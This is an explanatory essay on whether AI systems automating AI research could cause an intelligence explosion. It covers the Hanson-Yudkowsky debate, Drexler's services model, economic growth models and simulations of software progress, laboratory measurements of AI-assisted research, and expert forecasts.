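The plan requires a model that learns from its work. Today's models can leave notes for the next session, but Patel considers this a poor substitute. His August 2026 post, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, compares it to a series of students who each try the saxophone once, write down some notes and hand them to another beginner. In the 2025 essay, he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Some Anthropic staff were much more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei said the problem might be easier than it seems, and the researcher Sholto Douglas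 predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel and Douglas could both turn out to be right, because a "satisfying" solution might fall short of human-level learning.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Patel about what happens without such a solution. He thinks companies could get far more out of existing models by rearranging work around what those models do well.

Patel doubts that pooling will let one company pull far ahead, even though a better model attracts more customers and therefore more experience. He expects continual learning to improve gradually, as the ability to learn from a prompt has since GPT-3, and he expects rivals to work out each advance by using the product. Earlier advantages of this kind, such as data from chat users, haven't stopped the leading companies from overtaking one another every month or so. The intelligence explosion he describes would be fast for the economy but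 shared among several developers, which puts him closer to Hanson than to Yudkowsky.

### Research by many specialised services

Most of these arguments are about an AI, or many copies of one, that does research roughly as a scientist would. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could automate research without such a system. He described a large collection of AI services, each with a limited job and no need for broad competence or long-term goals. One might propose network designs, another might write the code, and others might run the tests and compare the results. As AI takes over more of these jobs, the whole collection improves faster, including the services that build new services.

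If Drexler is right, AI progress could accelerate sharply even though each service would need its own domain-specific structure. A developer would need good data and tests for each part of AI research, which is far less than it would need for the whole economy. Whoever ran the services would control the acceleration, and different companies could run different parts.

Yudkowsky had rejected this idea in the original debate. He compared an AI with human-like performance in only one field to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers. Biology research, for example, requires new hypotheses, abstract concepts and long-range planning, so he thought an AI that could do it could also learn many other jobs.

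Language models fall somewhere between what Yudkowsky and Drexler described. One general model can write code, search the literature and summarise results, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. But developers often run many separate instances, each with its own instructions and tools, and these behave a lot like Drexler's services. Drexler's view seems weakest where research depends on understanding the whole project. For example, after months of confusing experiments, somebody has to decide whether the idea, the code or the test is at fault, and a service that has seen only one of them is badly placed to do so.

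### How the 2008 predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, published online around mid-2023, reviews the 700-page debate and grades the predictions that events had since tested. It awards each one to the debater whose readers would have been less surprised by what happened.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
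| Which comes first, AI or software copies of brains? | Copies, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, once designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one AI project help others? | Yes | Not much | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Hardware and content | Algorithms | Hanson |
| How much does human content matter? | A great deal | Little, with the right architecture | Unclear |

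The overall verdict is that Hanson did a little better, but one reader chose the questions, and several commenters would have graded some of them differently.

Cyc is a database that now holds about 25 million facts and rules, which people entered by hand. In 2008 Hanson admired it and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky proposed replacing all the English names in the database with random symbols and asking what the program could still do. He thought it might be able to count. He was clearly right about Cyc, and modern AI systems don't use its knowledge at all. Writing content down by hand failed, but that isn't evidence that content is unimportant, since language models also depend on a vast amount of human knowledge, which they absorb from text.

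Hanson expected AI designs to converge, as car designs did after early competition between steam and petrol. He thought improvements would then spread easily. Most of the field has since settled on the transformer, and improvements to it help with speech, images and text. Yudkowsky expected the incompatible designs of 2008 to remain a barrier to sharing, and thought that even two AIs of the same design would each form concepts the other couldn't use.

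Some commenters objected that Yudkowsky was right about this last point, because companies still train each new language model from scratch. Engineers can merge two models by averaging their parameters, but only if both began from the same partly trained model. But one model can easily learn from another's written output, and developers now rely on this heavily. So methods and outputs spread quickly between projects, though models' internal workings mostly do not.

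The question about hardware was the most one-sided. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps from 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person's. Hanson expected progress to come when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously, which fairly describes how deep learning took off in 2012. From 2012 to 2020, the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold, while better algorithms brought a 44-fold gain by one estimate. A commenter replied that researchers in 2008 would have got further with the paper that introduced the transformer than with a shipment of modern chips. That may be true, but they would still have needed far more computing power than a desktop computer has.

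The grading does not settle how much human content matters, because AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4 support different answers. It wrongly lists OpenAI's Dota 2 program among the systems that needed human data to get started. That program learned through self-play, with rewards that people had designed. The language models are the best evidence for Hanson here, since they are by far the broadest systems.

Large general networks are the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side. He has since said that GPT-3 generalised more widely, and with a simpler design, than even he had argued it would, whereas Hanson had expected separate training for many domains. The grading found no clear prediction in the debate that simple designs would generalise so well, but Yudkowsky did predict that an AI with human-level ability in one demanding field could learn many others. One commenter thought the generality of current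 designs clearly counted in his favour. The grading leans towards Hanson on whether progress would take a few big insights or many small ones, citing OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's description of GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3.

Some people who have followed the debate think deep learning fits neither theory. Hanson expected competence to require a lot of separate engineering, but a single network learned law, chemistry and poetry by predicting text. Yudkowsky expected a small team to succeed with a few deep insights and little hardware, and he dismissed large, simple neural networks. Instead, big companies used a great deal of computation to train a fairly simple learner on a great deal of human writing, and it improved over several years.

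This reading is probably the most accurate, and it weakens both sides' forecasts of a takeoff. Hanson has been right so far that no company would get far ahead of the others. But this seems to be because a few rich companies can all buy chips and copy one another's methods, not because competence comes in separate pieces. If so, one company could still get far ahead by keeping an important method secret, and a general learner would let it use that lead in many fields at once.

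## Putting numbers on the effect

Once AI systems do AI research, two opposing forces decide whether progress speeds up. Better AI supplies more research effort, but researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Economists describe this contest with a model they first developed for ordinary technologies:

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the quality of AI software, including both data and algorithms, measured by how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computation. R is research effort, and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to added effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, but λ is usually lower because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same,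 the growth rate falls by about 29 per cent each time software doubles in quality.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so growth accelerates when λ/β exceeds 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency makes growth 7 per cent faster. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling makes it 7 per cent slower.

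### Estimating the returns to research

We can estimate λ/β from history. If software and research effort both grew at steady rates, the extra effort must have just made up for the growing difficulty. λ/β then equals the logarithmic growth rate of software divided by that of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that both grew about threefold a year, which gives a ratio of about 1, the threshold value.

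Small changes in these inputs have a large effect. In Epoch AI's newsletter, the researcher Anson Ho's personal best guess is that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Improvement in software per year | λ/β if research effort triples every year |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 |
| 3 times | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 2.1 |
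| 50 times | 3.6 |

The evidence can't narrow this range much. Companies rarely reveal how much computation they used to train a model, so researchers work from a few uncertain data points. The error bars on the estimates Ho collected run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. One method assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false, and a critic calculated that this could make measured growth up to nine times too fast. Research effort is also hard to measure, because head counts mix researchers with other staff and nobody has published how much laboratories spend on running AI for their own research.

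Davidson and Houlden, who work with the research group Forethought, made a more detailed estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They split research effort into thinking and experiments, and hold the computing power for experiments fixed, so better software increases only the thinking. This weakens the loop, and the test becomes whether r = λα/β exceeds 1, where α is the share of research effort that comes from thinking. They use a middle value of 0.5 for α.

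They started from a measurement of image-recognition software and adjusted it step by step.

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition efficiency compared with the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| The supply of computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
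| Researchers can't look for algorithms that suit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as the easy improvements run out | 1.2 |

Several of these steps rely heavily on guesswork. The upward adjustments almost triple the starting value, and the downward ones more than cancel them. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates at first.

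### Simulating a software explosion

Their simulation begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but progress speeds up much less because experiments still take computation and the copies duplicate some work. With λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, faster thinking multiplies the growth rate by 30^0.5, or about 5.5, and the extra copies multiply it by 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Together they make progress about 15 times as fast. After comparing this estimate with interviews and surveys of researchers, Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 for the speed-up, with a median of 8.

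If r stays above 1, the formula produces infinitely good software in a finite time. Suppose software used to double every three months and now doubles eight times as fast, every 11 days. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 3.4 per cent less time than the one before, and the formula makes software infinitely good after about eleven months. To avoid this, Davidson and Houlden assume a limit on how good software can get, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress then slows.

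They put the limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten beyond the software that first automates research. Matching human learning would account for four of those factors, since a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations and they assume that the first automated researcher will need 10²⁸ to train. They then argue that the brain itself has far too little data for its size, based on the formula developers use to balance parameters and text. That step is doubtful because the formula describes transformers, not brains.

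In the simulation, there is about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that they compress more than ten. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. Because these figures assume no new chips, real progress could be faster.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers another obstacle, the months it could take to train each new generation. If a training run takes three months, a company can finish at most four generations a year, however quickly its AI thinks of improvements. But the company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulation, their main conclusions held.

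They acknowledge that they don't model how AI would improve software, whether by generating data or by designing algorithms. An algorithm that AI invents in a day and a medical dataset that takes ten years to collect both count as improvements in S. The simulation therefore can't show how much a shortage of domain-specific data would slow the loop.

### If only the model work speeds up

In the experiment that paired seven model recipes with seven datasets, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 between 2019 and 2025, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Such gains multiply, so we compare their natural logarithms, which are 2.485 and 1.308. By this rough measure, data accounts for about 66 per cent of the total gain and recipes for about 34 per cent.

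Now suppose AI makes the work on model recipes ten times as fast but doesn't affect the work on data. If the two kinds of gain add up independently, total progress runs about four times as fast:

0.655 + (10 × 0.345) ≈ 4.1

But each new recipe might need new data before anyone can take the next step. Suppose a given amount of progress used to take 100 months, with 65.5 months spent on data and 34.5 on recipes. The recipe work shrinks to 3.45 months, but the data work still takes 65.5:

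100 / (65.5 + 3.45) ≈ 1.45

Even infinitely fast recipe work would make progress only 1.53 times as fast. So the same tenfold improvement could make progress four times as fast or less than 1.5 times as fast, depending on how the steps fit together.

These numbers are only illustrative. The calculation treats each side's share of the gains as its share of the time, and the experiment used tiny models, in which the two gains partly overlapped. Most of the data gains came from better filtering of web pages. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could do much of this work by training models on different selections of text and keeping the selection that works best. If AI also made data work three times as fast, total progress in the step-by-step case would rise from 1.45 to about 4 times its old speed.

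Greenblatt's point applies best when the data already exist or a computer can produce them, and much less when results take years to appear, as with a drug's long-term effects.

### Algorithms that need larger computers

Algorithmic progress could also slow if computing power stopped growing, a scenario that Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explores. Gundlach and colleagues found that a few improvements, above all the transformer, save more computation as training runs grow. By their projections, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the growing budgets developers actually used, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. At a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ operations, they became only 155 times more efficient, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the switch to transformers.

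In the growth model, halving the growth rate of software while research effort stays the same also halves λ/β. The ratio in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation would fall from 1 to about 0.5, and the ratio from Ho's faster estimate would fall from 2.1 to just above 1. Davidson and Houlden's estimate shouldn't be cut again, because they had already reduced it by a similar proportion to account for fixed hardware. Ho leans towards thinking that compute bottlenecks will prevent a dramatic acceleration, but doesn't rule one out.

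Forethought argues that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If larger computers make new kinds of algorithm possible, AI systems that start research when data centres are much larger may find improvements that nobody could have used before. These improvements would also be easier to spot. A badly built transformer might be only 100 times better than the older design, rather than 1,000 times, but researchers would still notice the improvement. This argument is plausible, but if it is right, past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones, so it gives little reason to expect any particular speed.

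The benefit of filtering data, by contrast, may shrink with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper that Forethought cites, found that filtering helps when computation is scarce but that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all. If that holds for the largest models, the factor of 12.0 from small models overstates what the largest ones gain from better filtering. The finding doesn't cover data that add something new, such as experts' answers or practice environments. Ho suggests that developers might even achieve a software explosion mainly by building better environments, since such progress may depend less on larger training runs.

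### A threshold that laboratories could measure

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, tried to turn the growth model into a test that laboratories could apply. In their test, a small gain in algorithmic efficiency makes the next model more capable, that model adds to research effort, and the extra effort improves algorithms again. If the second gain is larger than the first, progress accelerates without any more chips or people.

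They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In past models, a tenfold increase in training computation raised the score by about 15 points, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency should add about 0.065 points. If each point adds 15 per cent to research effort, 0.065 points add about 1 per cent. With λ/β at 1, that extra effort eventually produces another 1 per cent gain in efficiency, so 15 per cent per point is the threshold at which the loop sustains itself.

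Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If the earlier model gave no benefit, that is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is below the 15 per cent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of about nine times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, but that each point has been adding more to research effort than it used to.

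This conclusion depends heavily on how fast software is assumed to improve. If software improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, with research effort still tripling, λ/β would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

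The paper also distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which the rest of the economy needs. The loop depends only on narrow capabilities, and Cunningham and colleagues think these are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They add that a narrow system might bring about broad progress by inventing an algorithm that learns from very little data.

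Even within AI research, an acceleration might be short. Suppose half the computation in training goes to a process AI can improve and half to one it can't. Making the first process infinitely efficient would only halve the total computation. Progress would look very fast for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

Nobody outside the laboratories knows to what extent data limits this loop. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data and asked laboratories to publish them. They think better filtering of web text gives a one-time boost, while AI might keep helping to make new data for post-training. In a fuller version of their model, more capable AI also earns money, which pays for more chips and data. That could relieve a shortage, though more slowly than an improvement in software.

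### Objections to the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that forecasts of explosive growth need much stronger evidence than anyone has given. The hypothesis is that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim starts out improbable, and that ideas become harder to find in nearly every field. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because companies put far more people and money into the research.

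The growth model already includes this objection, since β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The disagreement is about whether extra AI researchers can make up for that. Thorstad replies that a small decline in productivity becomes very large over many rounds of improvement, but he accepts that the decline may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. So his argument is much stronger against Davidson and Houlden's eleven-month path to infinity, which they also reject, than against their forecast of three years' progress in one year.

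He also warns about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the last tenth stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Physics and the supply of energy, materials and money also impose limits. Growth that looks explosive can end for such reasons. A famous model from 1960 closely fitted the growth of the world's population and projected an infinite population by 2026.

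Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computation have produced only steady gains in Elo rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. The same results can be described as slow growth in rating or fast growth in the odds of winning. Neither scale measures how much a better AI adds to research, which is the useful measure for an intelligence explosion.

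Thorstad also considers Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a machine could improve rapidly by absorbing more content, such as the whole Library of Congress. He answers that humanity already has this knowledge and that its benefits have been limited. This is a fair reason to doubt that reading alone would produce a superintelligence, but a weaker reason to doubt that reading could bring large gains, because no individual has ever been able to combine what all those books contain.

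### What the laboratories have measured

The most common measurements show how much researchers use AI and how much they think it helps. Cunningham and colleagues collected the figures below. The third comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Measured by | What they measured | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2026 | Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gain | 1.4 to 2 times |
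| Anthropic, 2026 | Its staff's estimates of their productivity gain | About 4 times |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Lines of code merged per engineer per day since 2024 | About 8 times |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Share of research computation used to run coding AI, over six months | 100 times |

None of these measures faster progress. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and eight times as many lines of code may contain far fewer than eight times as many useful ideas. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. This spending shows that researchers find AI worth buying, but not how much it helps their research.

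METR tested research output more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, according to The Decoder. Much of that time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. The models found some speedups cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the models' progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while spending on people continued to bring results.

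In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such agents to a robot that picks the apples it can reach and leaves the rest to people. If this is right, giving an agent more time won't help much, but a more capable agent might be able to do most of the work. A contest result from one generation of models can therefore go out of date quickly.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Anthropic also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are consistent, because if Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, the research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. This is a rough estimate,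 since Claude probably speeds up some of the remaining work too.

Outside tests also suggest that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, though a newer OpenAI model did similarly on one of them. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, while other measures of its models were rising.

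### What forecasters expect

Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the gains from better software. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system that "could autonomously build its own successor". Such a system could exist without a threefold acceleration if each successor took a long time to train or was only slightly better than the last.

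*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026 that asked about a much broader ability. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. A system could do excellent AI research for years before it met this definition, because it would also have to master every one of these occupations that has little written data. But the institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

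The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked more directly about present methods in a survey for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Most of the 475 respondents were academics, and 76 per cent of those who answered the question thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey came before the rapid gains of 2026, so the same people might answer differently now. The question also leaves out the possibility that matters most for an intelligence explosion, which is that present methods can't produce AGI themselves but can produce an AI good enough at research to find a method that can.
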